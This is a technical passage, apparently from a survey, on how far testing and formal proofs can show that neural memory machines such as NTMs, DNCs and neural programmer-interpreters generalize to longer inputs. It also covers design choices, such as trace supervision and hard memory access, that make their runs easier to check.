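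A model with under 1% error when multiplying random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. With the same zeros, it got 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right. One model failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way. A random string of 100 digits begins with 99 zeros once in 10⁹⁹ cases, so a random test set will almost certainly not contain one.

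If n random tests all succeed, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million successes, the rate could still be about three per million, and this bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A tester who knows the algorithm can do better by picking inputs likely to make the program fail, such as 999…9 + 1, but this finds only the failures the tester thought to look for.

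### Longer inputs and a drifting controller

Long runs are the most obvious strain on a memory machine. The NTM that output one vector twice while copying 120, and Silva's processor, which began making errors around step 494, had both looked fine on shorter runs. The DNC also often does badly on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Ofner and Kern (2021), who studied this problem in *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, suspect that the controller's state slowly drifts into regions it never visited during training, where it hasn't learned how to behave.

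They tried two remedies. One squashes every number in the controller's state into the range from −1 to 1 at each step. The other adds a term to the training loss that rewards the controller for returning to earlier states:

loss = 0.9·(error on the task) + 0.1·(1 − average similarity of the five closest pairs of states)

The two remedies were tested on seven tasks, including copying, sorting, adding and searching. Each could improve results on longer inputs, but only for some tasks. Using both also allowed a trained DNC to be given a larger memory without retraining. When a DNC generalized, its controller's states often formed loops.

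If the loop closed exactly, so that the controller returned to the same state after every item, and it read the same kind of thing from memory each time, it would have to treat the thousandth item like the tenth. Showing this would be much of a proof. A loop in a plot shows only that the states return close to where they were, and small gaps can add up. Squashing keeps every number in the state within a fixed range for inputs of any length, but the controllers had 128 such numbers, so a state could stay within that range and still be unlike any that training produced.

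### What a proof can decide

No general method of verification can exist for an idealized machine with unlimited time and unlimited memory or precision. Such a machine can be *universal*, meaning it can run any program a computer can run. Siegelmann and Sontag proved this for recurrent networks in 1995, and Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved it for attention in 2021. He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, point out that such proofs put the unbounded part of the computation into the precision of a number or into an address.

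Because these networks are universal, some questions about them are *undecidable*. Suppose a checker could take any such network and any input and determine whether the network ever emits its end marker. We could then build a network that runs a given program and emits the marker when the program halts, and use the checker to determine whether the program halts. Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that for every program, so the checker can't exist. This rules out a method that works on all networks, but a proof about one particular network may still be easy.

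Real machines are finite, so in principle a computer could answer every such question about them. A memory matrix of 16 rows by 16 columns, with 8-bit numbers, holds 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 bits and has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible states. If the machine gets no further input, it must return to an earlier state within as many steps as the memory and controller together have possible states, and from then on it repeats itself. To settle a question about all inputs, a computer could start from the initial state and keep adding every state reachable in one more step until it finds no new ones.

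Even a tiny memory of 2,048 bits has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible states, or about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶. A memory with 256 rows of 64 numbers, at 32 bits each, holds 524,288 bits. Running the program on every input is realistic only when few inputs are permitted, as with Lee and colleagues' counting programs.

Finite memory also limits what can be proved. A machine with 2,048 bits of storage can't copy every string of 2,049 bits, because at least two of the strings would leave it in the same state. "Correct at every length" must therefore mean either that the program is correct if memory grows with the input, or that it is correct at every length that fits in the memory it has.

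### Bounding every value at once

One way to avoid checking the huge number of states individually is to track a range for each number instead of its exact value. Suppose two memory locations hold 0.2 and 0.8, the first read weight lies between 0.85 and 0.95, and the second lies between 0.05 and 0.15. The smallest possible read is then 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.21, and the largest is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.31. Each bound takes two multiplications and an addition, and together they cover all of the infinitely many weightings in those ranges.

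The range is wider than it needs to be. If the weights sum to one, the first and second can't both be at their smallest, so the true range is 0.23 to 0.29. Simple range calculations treat the numbers as independent, and the extra width from each step of a run carries over to the next.

Even without this waste, the machine's own update can widen the range until it is useless, as happens with the error limit for the relaxed Atari emulator. An error of 0.001 that grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step reaches 0.12 after 50 steps and 13.8 after 100.

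An update that shrinks errors behaves quite differently. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by 0.9 and adds at most 0.001 of new error. If the error is at most 0.01 before a step, it is at most

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.01

after the step. The error starts at zero, so it never exceeds 0.01, however long the run. This is a complete proof for every length, and it took one line. A statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves is an *inductive invariant*. Programmers have long used invariants to reason about loops.

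*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) applied the idea to recurrent networks. The only earlier general method was *unrolling*, which joins one copy of the network for each time step and passes the result to a verifier for feedforward networks. Verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the unrolled network, which makes long runs impractical to verify.

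The method uses a single copy of the network and replaces its recurrent memory with an extra input that may take any value the invariant permits at step t. If the verifier finds no bad output for any permitted value at any step up to a chosen limit, no real run within that limit can produce one. The verifier also checks the invariant itself, by assuming it holds at step t and looking for a way to break it at step t + 1.

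Their small example is a network with one stored number v, which starts at zero and changes according to

v ← max(0, v + x)

where each input x lies between −3 and 3. The output is the new v, and the question is whether it can reach 16 within five steps. Three possible invariants show how the search for one works:

| Proposed limit on the stored number before step t | Does every step preserve it? | Largest output the limit allows by step 5 |
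|---|---|---|
| 2(t − 1) | No, an input of 3 breaks it at once | – |
| 3(t − 1) | Yes | 3 × 4 + 3 = 15 |
| 3.5(t − 1) | Yes | 3.5 × 4 + 3 = 17 |

The middle limit proves that the output stays below 16. The first is too tight to be true, and the last is true but too loose to prove this. The software finds a suitable slope by binary search, raising the slope when a step breaks the limit and lowering it when the limit holds but is too loose.

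When a network stores several numbers, the limits on them depend on one another. Suppose a network adds a second stored number and an input of up to 3 to the first at each step, and we want to prove that the first is at most 8t after step t. If the second is always zero, a limit of 8(t − 1) before the step is enough to prove this. If the second can grow by 2 per step, the limits allow the first to reach 3 + 10(t − 1) after step t. This exceeds 8t from the fourth step on, so the proof fails. Jacoby and colleagues use an optimization program to find limits that work together.

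They tested the method on six networks of about 220 neurons that identify a speaker from a voice sample. For each network, they took 25 samples and each run length from 2 to 20 steps, and asked whether changing every input number by up to 0.01 could make the second most likely speaker overtake the first. The method proved that it could not in 1,919 of the 2,850 cases (67%) and could not decide the other 931. On a smaller network, it answered a question about a run of 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

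The method proved less for longer runs. Its limits rise linearly with t, while the real values in these networks typically don't increase much, so the gap between them widens even if nothing in the network is getting worse.

A DNC would be harder to verify. Its reads multiply weights by memory contents, and both change during the run, whereas most verifiers of this kind handle linear constraints. The networks here were also small, with only 2, 4 or 8 memory units per recurrent layer. The property was weaker than correctness, since an answer can stay the same under small changes to the input and still be wrong. To prove that a machine adds correctly, we need an invariant that relates its memory to the task, such as "every column to the right of the pointer already holds the correct digit of the sum".

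### Base cases and recursive steps

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, proved an invariant of that kind for a trained network by changing how the network runs. They started from Reed and de Freitas's 2016 *neural programmer-interpreter* (NPI), whose controller is an LSTM that calls named subprograms. At each step the controller takes as input a small part of a scratch pad, the current program and its arguments, and either calls another program or returns to the caller. The simplest programs write a symbol or move a pointer. Training uses trace supervision on every call.

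For addition, the scratch pad has one row for each of the two numbers, one for carries and one for the result. The controller sees only the column under its pointers. The original ADD program loops, adding a column and moving left until no digits remain. The controller's state persists throughout the loop, so it could come to depend on how many columns the program has added.

Cai and colleagues changed the training traces so that ADD adds one column, moves left and then calls itself. The NPI resets the controller's state to zero at the start of every call. Each call to ADD therefore takes a fixed number of steps and can't depend on anything that the controller remembers from earlier columns. The proof then goes as follows:

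1. List every sequence of observations that can occur within one call.
2. Run the trained network on all of them, and check that it makes the same choices as a correct reference program.
3. It then handles numbers with a single column correctly, because the list includes that case.
4. Suppose it handles every problem with n columns correctly, including any incoming carry. Given n + 1 columns, the first call adds one column correctly, stores the carry and calls ADD on the n columns that remain. By assumption, that call gets them right.

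Steps 3 and 4 together cover every length. In symbols, what the tester has to check is

M(i) = P(i) for every i in V

where M is the trained network, P the reference program, and V the list of possible observation sequences. Without the reset, V would have no longest member and the check would never end.

The difficult part is getting V right. The proof is incomplete if V leaves out a sequence that can occur, and if V includes impossible sequences, the reference program may not define the right choice for them. Cai and colleagues therefore start by listing the input sequences the controller can receive at the beginning of a valid problem. They add the sequences it could receive after each operation, repeating this until the list stops growing, and then find actual problems that together produce every sequence in the list.

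| Task | Traces used for training | Problems needed for verification |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | 20,181 |
| Bubble sort (modified) | 3 | 1 array of ten numbers |
| Ordering the nodes of a graph | 6 | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4 | 1 array of ten numbers |

The trained networks passed every check. The figure for addition comes from two neighbouring columns, which contain four digits, and an incoming carry of 0 or 1. These give 10⁴ × 2 = 20,000 combinations, and the ends of the numbers add a few more.

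A single array is enough to verify quicksort because the controller receives only the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether one number is less than or equal to another, and a well-chosen array produces every sequence of answers that can arise. In the original bubble sort, the controller received the digits themselves, which made the list of cases to check much longer. The modified version gives the controller the result of the comparison instead, and can also sort anything that has an order.

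The test results are consistent with the proofs. The looping version of quicksort sorted every array of seven numbers it was given, 73.3% of those with 11 and 3.3% of those with 30, while the recursive version sorted every array it was given, up to length 70. For addition, both versions handled numbers of up to 5,000 digits without a mistake, so testing couldn't distinguish them. Only the recursive version has a proof that gives a reason to expect correct answers on longer numbers.

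The addition proof excludes some of the inputs that the Neural GPU had trouble with, because it assumes that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros. Cai and colleagues say that the tester could drop these assumptions, though allowing leading zeros would require a slightly larger verification set. The proof also assumes that the scratch pad, pointers and call stack, which are ordinary code, work correctly. People built the lists of observations by reasoning about the reference program, and a mistake there would go unnoticed. An early version of quicksort worked equally well in practice, but it had more functions and observations, and the group changed the algorithm because it was too hard to analyse.

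Most importantly, the programmer already has a correct program P and trains the network to imitate it step by step. The resulting guarantee about the network doesn't help with tasks for which nobody can write P. It also doesn't extend to inputs such as photographs of digits, where V could be infinite. An ordinary DNC with a recurrent controller doesn't meet the first requirement, because nothing resets its state.

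### When short inputs settle long ones

He and Wu's preprint describes a more general condition under which behaviour on short inputs fixes behaviour on long ones. It defines a *situation* as everything that a machine's next action depends on: the controller's state, the current symbol and whatever the machine has just read from memory. Whether the condition holds depends on whether longer inputs keep producing new situations.

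A machine can reverse a string by labeling the kth symbol "position k" and having its controller read these labels. If it is trained only on strings of up to 40 symbols, the training data doesn't determine what it does at position 41. He and Wu call a quantity like this position label a *coordinate*. They show that for any machine that reads a coordinate, there is another that behaves identically on every training input but differently on some longer input.

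The second machine has a counter that its controller can change but cannot read. The machine raises the counter by one for each symbol that arrives. To answer, it looks up the symbol it stored when the counter last had its present value, outputs that symbol and lowers the counter by one. The controller receives only whether the earlier counter value matches the present one and what was stored there. This information is a *coincidence*, and it has the same few possible outcomes at any string length. The machine can be in only eight situations, and all of them have occurred by the time it has reversed strings of length 2.

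Let N* be the smallest length such that every situation a correct procedure can reach occurs on some input of length N* or less. Then any machine that acts like the procedure on all inputs up to length N* acts like it on every input that fits in memory. The proof is again by induction, this time over steps. If the machine and the procedure have acted alike up to some step of a long input, they are in the same situation at that step. That situation also occurs on some input of length N* or less, where they act alike, so they act alike here too.

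N* is 2 for reversal and 9 for binary addition. He and Wu measured these values but did not prove them. They ran hand-written procedures on 200 random inputs at each length up to 60 and noted when new situations stopped appearing. Random inputs are a poor way to find rare situations, as the long carries showed, so a tester who wanted a proof would have to derive the list of situations from the program, as Cai and colleagues did.

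"Acts exactly like" also requires the machine to make the same memory moves and writes, as well as give correct answers. A controller with more states than the task needs can get short inputs right in some other way, for instance by holding the whole string in its state, or by counting symbols and changing its behaviour after a certain number. If the task needs 2 controller states and the controller has 100, it can answer correctly up to length 48 and still get an input of length 49 wrong.

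He and Wu trained machines to reverse strings of at most five symbols, and every one worked at lengths of up to 500. With a larger counter fitted after training, these machines reversed a string of a million symbols without error. The machines trained to add on inputs of up to ten symbols, one more than N*, learned a rule that matched addition on short inputs but not on longer ones. Training on inputs of up to 20 symbols nearly removed the problem, and machines trained this way scored 97.5 to 99.1% at lengths from 41 to 500. None of the 21 machines trained on inputs shorter than N* worked at greater lengths.

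The theorem assumes a controller with finitely many states. The trained controllers have continuous states, although noise during training pushes these toward a few discrete values. The million-symbol result is therefore a successful test, but strictly speaking the theorem does not cover it. The counter is also finite because it is made of cycles. With cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 steps, it returns to its starting value after 2,310 steps. If a lookup has to distinguish two moments that are 2,310 steps apart, the machine can retrieve the wrong symbol.

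The match between counter values must also be exact, and this is the condition that a DNC breaks. Take an ordinary content lookup with strength 10, and suppose that the right row has a similarity of 1 to the key and every other row a similarity of 0.5. The weight on the right row is

1 / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−5))

where N is the number of rows in the memory.

| Rows | Weight on the right row |
|---|---|
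| 3 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |

The key and the right row are the same in every case, but the value that the controller receives depends on how many other rows there are. A longer input that needs a larger memory therefore produces values that no short input produced, so the list of situations can never be completed. He and Wu make the related point that a blurred match is strong for nearby counter values and weak for distant ones, so the read carries information about distance, which is a coordinate.

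One experiment tested the effect of blur by retraining the machines on five tasks and leaving the counter values soft at test time. All of them fitted the training lengths. At length 500, accuracy fell to between 48 and 71% on every task that required looking up earlier symbols, but stayed perfect on a task that needed no lookup.

He and Wu's most practical idea is a test of whether a machine reads coordinates, which needs only short inputs. The tester gives the machine a short string but shifts every counter value, or any step number that the controller receives, by the same amount. The shift can't affect a machine that reads only coincidences. He and Wu tried this on machines that received the step number as an extra input. The shift changed 33 to 55% of the answers from machines that did modular arithmetic, and these machines scored only 29 to 67% at length 500. It changed at most 0.05%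 of the answers from the machines for reversal, copying and stack operations, which were perfect at length 500. So, at least for these tasks, the short test identified the machines that would fail on long inputs.

### Proofs that use an explanation

A DNC has neither resets nor exact matches, but someone who understands how it gets its answer may still be able to prove that it works correctly. Suppose a trained machine stores 20 digits, each in its own row and under its own label, and must return the digit for a given label. There are 10²⁰ ways to choose the digits and 20 possible queries. At a billion runs per second, trying every combination would take over 60,000 years.

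Now suppose inspection suggests that the machine finds the row with the right label and returns its digit. This explanation shows what to check:

1. Compare each of the 20 lookup keys with each of the 20 stored labels, which takes 400 comparisons. Say that every key has a similarity of 1 to its own label and at most 0.5 to any other.
2. With a lookup strength of 20, each wrong row gets at most exp(−10) = 0.000045 times the weight of the right row. Together the 19 wrong rows get less than 0.0009.
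3. Two digits differ by at most 9, so the value read is within 9 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.008 of the right digit.
4. Rounding to the nearest whole number therefore gives the right digit every time.

Four hundred comparisons and a little arithmetic replace 2 × 10²¹ runs. A *compact proof* like this one is short because the explanation shows which details don't matter, here the digits in the other 19 rows. Rounding removes the small remaining error, as it did in the relaxed Atari emulator. Kurach and colleagues' argument about copying arrays of any length also started from an explanation.

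The proof has to cover the whole machine, including parts that the explanation leaves out, such as the direct path from a DNC's controller to its output. If the tester can show that this path never shifts the output by more than 0.3, the total error is below 0.31 and rounding still works. If the tester can only prove a limit of 0.6, the proof fails, though the machine may still be correct. The tester would then have to find out what the direct path does and prove a tighter limit. The proof also has to cover the writes, because the argument so far has assumed that each row holds its digit exactly.

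A wrong explanation will fail at some step of this process. If the machine returned whatever is in row 1, for example, the keys would not pick out the right labels, and the first step would fail. A proof has to cover every input in its stated scope, whereas an interchange test can miss a rare exception because it only samples pairs of runs.

A larger memory also needs a higher lookup strength, because the weight on the wrong rows grows in proportion to their number. For each tenfold increase in rows, the strength must rise by about 4.6 to keep the same guarantee. If it stays at 20, the argument still works for 1,000 rows, where the error is at most 0.41, but not for 2,000. The machine might still be right with 2,000 rows, because few memories would have every wrong label at a similarity of 0.5 and every wrong digit 9 away from the right one. To prove it, the tester would have to know more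 about which labels can occur together.

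## Building the machine so that its runs can be checked

A DNC is hard to check mainly because its designers built it to be easy to train. It averages over memory locations so that gradient descent can train it, and its training rewards only right answers, so the procedure it learns can be messy. Someone still designing the machine can change both the averaging and the training, though this usually limits what the machine can learn.

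### Supplying part of the trace

The smallest change is to keep the soft machine and add trace supervision, which trains it on labels for the steps of a run. Silva's processor and the recursive programs of Cai and colleagues learned from labels on every step. In *Training Neural Machines with Trace-Based Supervision*, Mirman, Dimitrov and colleagues (2018) studied how much a machine gains when only some steps are labelled.

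In one of their tasks, Flip3rd, an NTM must copy a string of bits but flip the third, so that 0100 becomes 0110. An NTM that learns only from inputs and outputs can easily overfit, and the heads of one such machine moved around the memory in no recognizable order. Another NTM generalized to longer strings, but its log was still hard to interpret. The machine read the third bit with less weight than the others, though it is unclear whether this helped to flip the bit, and its head movements became erratic near the end. When the group supplied the correct read-head positions for 10% of the training examples, training always produced a clean solution, in which the machine writes the string to memory and then reads it back in the same order.

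Such hints enter training as an extra term in the loss. One simple form is

loss = error in the output + λ·Σ −ln w(t)

where the sum runs over the steps t that have a hint, w(t) is the weight that the machine puts on the correct location at that step, and λ sets how much the hints count. A weight of 0.5 on the correct location adds 0.69 to the sum, a weight of 0.9 adds 0.11, and a weight of 1 adds nothing. Steps without a hint still learn from the error in the output.

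A teacher can label only the parts of a trace that have a known meaning:

| Part of the trace | In an NTM | In an NRAM | Can a teacher supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory access | Head positions and movements | Addresses passed to READ and WRITE | Yes |
| Choice of operations | – | The circuit for each step | Yes |
| Stored data | Rows in a learned code | Whole numbers in registers and memory cells | Yes in an NRAM; in an NTM only by fixing the code beforehand |
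| Controller state | Numbers without a set meaning | The same | No |

What the machine learns depends on which parts the teacher labels. Without labels on its gates, Silva's processor produced roughly the right register values but often selected the wrong operation.

In experiments on NTMs and NRAMs, Mirman and colleagues found that training with partial traces improved convergence and generalization, even when the traces contained noise. On a more complex task, an NRAM trained with such hints generalized better than the DNGPU, a 2017 successor to the Neural GPU. The DNGPU is hard to interpret, so a teacher can label little of what it does.

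These hints require less of the teacher than the program outlines that Bošnjak and colleagues used, because they are about particular runs and don't have to form a program. The teacher still needs some idea of how a solution would use the machine's parts. Hints also favour one procedure over others that may be just as good. The NRAM that copied every array element twice was correct, but hints based on a normal copying loop would have penalized it.

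If nobody can supply traces, a model can try to infer them. *Improving Neural Program Synthesis with Inferred Execution Traces* (Shin et al., 2018) did this for Karel, a small language for steering a robot around a grid. The system infers a trace from an example's input and output, then infers a program from the trace. This raised accuracy from 77.12% to 81.3%. But an inferred trace can reach the right output by the wrong steps, so it is a less reliable label than a trace from a known program.

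### Designs that need every step

NTMs and NRAMs can learn from any number of hints, including none, because the gradient of the output error passes back through every step. The neural programmer-interpreter and Memory Networks, an early design that looks up stored facts, can't do this. Mirman and colleagues explain that some quantities in these machines jump when a parameter changes slightly, so each training example has to include the correct value of every such quantity.

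Suppose a run makes 100 hard choices and the training data labels 95 of them. The other five get no training signal from this run, though in a soft machine the error in the answer would still train them. A mistake at one of the five can also put the machine in a state for which the later labels are wrong.

Complete traces take a lot of work to produce, but they give a log in which every entry is a single named call rather than a blend. Cai and colleagues relied on such a log for their proofs, though their traces came from a program already known to be correct.

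Chen, Liang and colleagues built the Neural-Symbolic Stack Machine, which learns without labelled traces. A neural network generates a trace, and a symbolic machine with a stack executes it. The system generalized perfectly in four domains, including SCAN, a benchmark of commands such as "jump twice" that the system must translate into actions. Because the answer comes from executing the trace, the trace shows how the system computed it. But it is as hard as before to find out why the network generated that particular trace, and training has to discover useful traces without any examples.

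### A correct log of the wrong computation

Trace supervision trains the machine to produce the right trace but not to use it, and a better score on the labelled steps won't fix this.

Take the lookup machine from earlier, which stores red 2 and blue 7 and must return the number for red. Suppose the training loss rewards it for answering 2 and, as trace supervision, for pointing its read head at red's row. The controller could keep both numbers in its own state, answer from there, and still point the head at the correct row. Both parts of the loss would then be zero, and the log would show the correct read even though the answer didn't depend on it. Without trace supervision, training would not push an unused head toward the right row, so the bypass would be easier to notice. Franke and colleagues found that controllers do bypass their memory in practice.

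When training has forced a signal to look right, that signal is weak evidence of where the answer came from. The unlabelled parts of the trace are more informative. In Flip3rd, the hints covered only the read head, so the orderly writes in the clean run are stronger evidence than the orderly reads.

The row swap from earlier settles the question. We put a 9 in red's row just before the read and see whether the answer changes to 9.

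A designer can also build this check into training by altering rows in some of the training runs and changing the target answers to match. A bypass then raises the loss, so gradient descent pushes the weights toward removing it. This takes extra training runs, and it works only if the designer knows how each alteration should change the answer.

A more drastic remedy is to remove the direct path and compute the output from the read vector alone. A controller that has kept the 2 in its state could still write it to an empty row and read it back, so the designer would have to restrict writing as well. The controller also loses the useful ability to affect the answer directly, because anything it works out must first pass through memory.

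### Discrete control with exact gradients

Another option is not to use gradient descent to choose the operations and branches. Sheneman (2026), in *Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program*, describes a system in which a language model or a search procedure proposes a program, and gradient descent adjusts its numerical constants while its structure stays fixed.

The system, called the Native Differentiable Virtual Machine, works like this:

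1. An interpreter runs the program in the ordinary way, with one operation at a time and one branch at each condition.
2. Each time it does arithmetic on numbers that may need a gradient, it adds an entry to a record called the *tape*. Comparisons, lookups and jumps add no entries.
3. After the run, it goes through the tape backwards and uses the chain rule to work out how each constant affected the result.

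The gradient is exact for the path that ran. Here is a small program with three constants, θ, a and b:

if x < θ, return a·x; otherwise return b·x

Suppose x = 2, θ = 3, a = 1 and b = 5, and the right answer is 10. The program takes the first branch and returns 2, so the squared error is 64. The gradient for a is 2 × (2 − 10) × 2 = −32, so raising a will reduce the error. The gradients for b and θ are both zero, even though lowering θ below 2 would make the program take the second branch and return 10.

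A soft branch would provide that information. With half the weight on each branch, the program returns 6, and following the gradient would shift weight to the second branch. But the original program cannot return 6 with these constants. Sheneman accepts the missing gradient as a real property of a program with branches. The differentiable Atari emulator also ran on hard values, but it used gradients from a softened machine.

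Standard automatic differentiation already treats branches this way when applied to an interpreter, so the paper's contribution is speed. In the earlier version, built on the PyTorch library, packaging values and walking through the interpreter took 85 to 90% of the time for a forward run, and arithmetic took about 1% or less. The new system keeps numbers apart from symbols and addresses, so it can walk through a program once for many sets of constants. Running 256 sets at once cut the time per set by a factor of about 60, or about 21 when an outside optimizer called the system. In a search with a fixed time budget, the new system fitted 23.8 times as many candidate programs as the earlier version.

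The two versions also agreed on outputs and gradients across the test programs, including an 80-step Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. All 600 checks in a randomized test passed, as did 1,500 in a second run. Sheneman has not yet proved that the gradients are always correct.

None of this measures whether people find the runs easier to check, but the design does make some checking easier, because there are no gates to harden and an ordinary interpreter can replay the run. If different sets of constants lead to different branches, the system detects the split and runs each branch only for the sets that took it. Sheneman suggests using this to log which changes to a constant make the program take a different branch, though that tool doesn't exist yet.

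The restrictions are fairly severe, since the supported language excludes overwriting, exceptions, and input or output during a run. The speed advantage also disappears if someone optimizes one program for long enough, because compiling that program separately then takes less time overall. That point came after 213 to about 42,000 optimization steps, depending on the program. For someone who wants a machine to learn an algorithm, the largest drawback is that something else has to find the algorithm first.

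### Reading one location at a time

A model can also learn to make discrete choices without labels, by trying them at random and being rewarded for success. Andrychowicz and Kurach (2016) applied this method to memory access in *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory*.

Their memory is a binary tree. The leaves are the memory locations, and each inner node holds a learned summary of what lies below it. To find a location, the machine starts at the top and turns left or right at each node until it reaches a leaf, instead of comparing a key with every location. This takes five turns with 32 leaves and seven with 128. A log entry such as "left, right, right, left, right" identifies exactly one location.

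During training, the machine picks each turn at random, using a probability that it computes from the node's summary and the controller's state. A method called REINFORCE then makes the turns that led to good outputs more likely. The signal is noisy, because reversing a list of 32 items takes at least 160 turns and the reward doesn't single out the bad ones. Andrychowicz and Kurach reduced the noise by giving less credit for outputs that came much later and by comparing each reward with a learned baseline. They also began with small trees and added a penalty that grows without limit as a turn becomes certain, to keep the machine exploring. (For their soft NRAM, Kurach and colleagues suggested the opposite, a penalty late in training on uncertain values in registers and memory.)

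In testing, the machine always takes the more likely turn, so its runs are deterministic. This table compares it with an LSTM that uses ordinary soft attention. It gives the share of output sequences with at least one wrong bit:

| Task | Attention, training lengths | Tree, training lengths | Attention, 2–4 times longer | Tree, 2–4 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
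| Searching a sorted list | 0.04% | 0.12% | 0.52% | 1.68% |
| Merging two sorted lists | 16% | 0% | 100% | 2.48% |

Training used trees with up to 32 leaves, while the longer inputs used a tree with 128. The tree machine also learned to sort and sorted longer lists well, but it failed to generalize on addition. Soft attention was slightly better than hard access at searching.

These two machines differ in more than the hardness of their reads, so a fairer comparison is with a soft version of the same tree, which reads an average of all the leaves and updates every leaf a little at each step. The weight of a leaf is the product of the probabilities of the turns that lead to it. Andrychowicz and Kurach found that the soft version was slightly easier to train but generalized less well to larger memories. They give no figures or explanation, but one plausible cause is that each extra level of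 the tree takes weight away from the right leaf. If every correct turn has probability 0.95, the hard version reads the right leaf whether the tree has 32, 128 or 1,024 leaves, while the soft version gives that leaf 77%, 70% and 60% of the weight, respectively.

Knowing which leaf the machine read doesn't explain how the machine found that leaf. In a small sorting example with eight leaves, the log shows the machine visiting the smallest remaining value each time. To learn how it chose the correct branches, Andrychowicz and Kurach had to study the six-number summaries in the inner nodes. They worked out that one of the six numbers indicates whether the smallest remaining value lies to the right. Each access can also change the leaf and updates every summary on the path back to the top, so with 32 leaves each step involves six nodes.

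### One destination per step

Errors are easier to trace if each step can change only one thing. In Silva's processor, an instruction names its destination register, and the machine copies every other register unchanged. Silva can therefore separate the error in the register that should have changed from the error in the registers that should not have. A copied register can be wrong only if an earlier step wrote the wrong value to it.

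Suppose four registers start with A = 0.6, B = 0.3, C = 0 and D = 0, and the machine runs this program from Silva's operation bank. At step 2 it mistakenly runs AND instead of SUB.

| Step | Instruction | Correct value | Value written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C ← A ADD B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | D ← A SUB B | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 3 | B ← SHR of C | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | A ← B ADD D | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The final answer, in A, is wrong. Step 4 wrote it by correctly adding 0.45 and 0.18 to get 0.63, so one of its operands was wrong. That operand came from D, which only step 2 wrote. Step 2 had the right operands but produced the wrong result, so the error began there. The tester doesn't have to examine steps 1 and 3 in detail. In a program of 1,000 steps, this kind of search can skip nearly all of them.

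A soft write at step 2 that put a tenth of its weight on the other registers would also have changed A, B and C slightly. Every later value would then depend on every earlier write, and the tester would have to decide which of many small errors mattered.

The benefit shrinks if the written value also comes from another source. One version of Silva's processor blends the operation's result with a value from a separate memory before writing it, so a tester has to check that memory as well as the operands. This version rounds the result to a multiple of 1/255 before the blend but not after, so the stored value may not be such a multiple.

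A Transformer Program similarly stores each attention unit's output in a separate named variable. Sheneman's interpreter is stricter, because it stores new data structures in fresh locations and never overwrites old ones. Each address then refers to the same data for the whole run, but the store keeps growing.

Programs get longer when the machine can write only one register per step. An NRAM can exchange two registers in one step, but a single-write machine needs three steps and a spare register. If the machine also has to choose the destination, that is one more hard choice to learn. Silva's main tests avoided this by including the destination in each instruction. The processor did much worse when Silva hid the name of the operation.

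Finding errors this way also depends on a correct reference interpreter. For a separate experiment, Silva wrote one for the basic instructions of RISC-V, a public processor standard, so that it had an outside definition to match. He tested it on 8,192 generated programs and on 16,384 cases that checked general properties, such as whether loading a stored value returns that value, but this is not an official compliance test. A learned controller then had to predict how each instruction would affect the program counter, memory and registers. The most successful version was given precomputed facts, including whether a branch condition held, so its task was much easier than running the instructions unaided.

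### Choosing among the designs

| Design choice | Question it makes answerable | Cost to learning |
|---|---|---|
| Partial trace supervision | Did the machine follow the intended procedure at the labelled steps? | Someone must know a suitable procedure, and training may rule out other correct ones |
| Complete traces with hard choices | Which named operation ran at each step? | Every hard choice needs a label, usually from an existing program |
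| Training on altered memory rows | Does the answer depend on the row in the log? | Extra training runs, with a known answer for each alteration |
| Output computed only from memory reads | Which stored value did the answer come from? | The controller can't contribute to the answer directly |
| A symbolic machine that executes a generated trace | Which steps produced the answer? | Training has to find useful traces |
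| Discrete control with exact gradients | Which branch ran, and how did each constant affect the result? | No gradient points to a better branch, so the program must come from elsewhere |
| Hard, sampled memory access | Which single location did the machine read? | Learning from rewards is noisy and needs extra techniques |
| One named destination per step | At which step did an error begin? | Programs take more steps, and the destination is another hard choice |
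| Storage without overwriting | What did this address hold when the machine used it? | The machine can't learn procedures that update data in place, and memory use grows |
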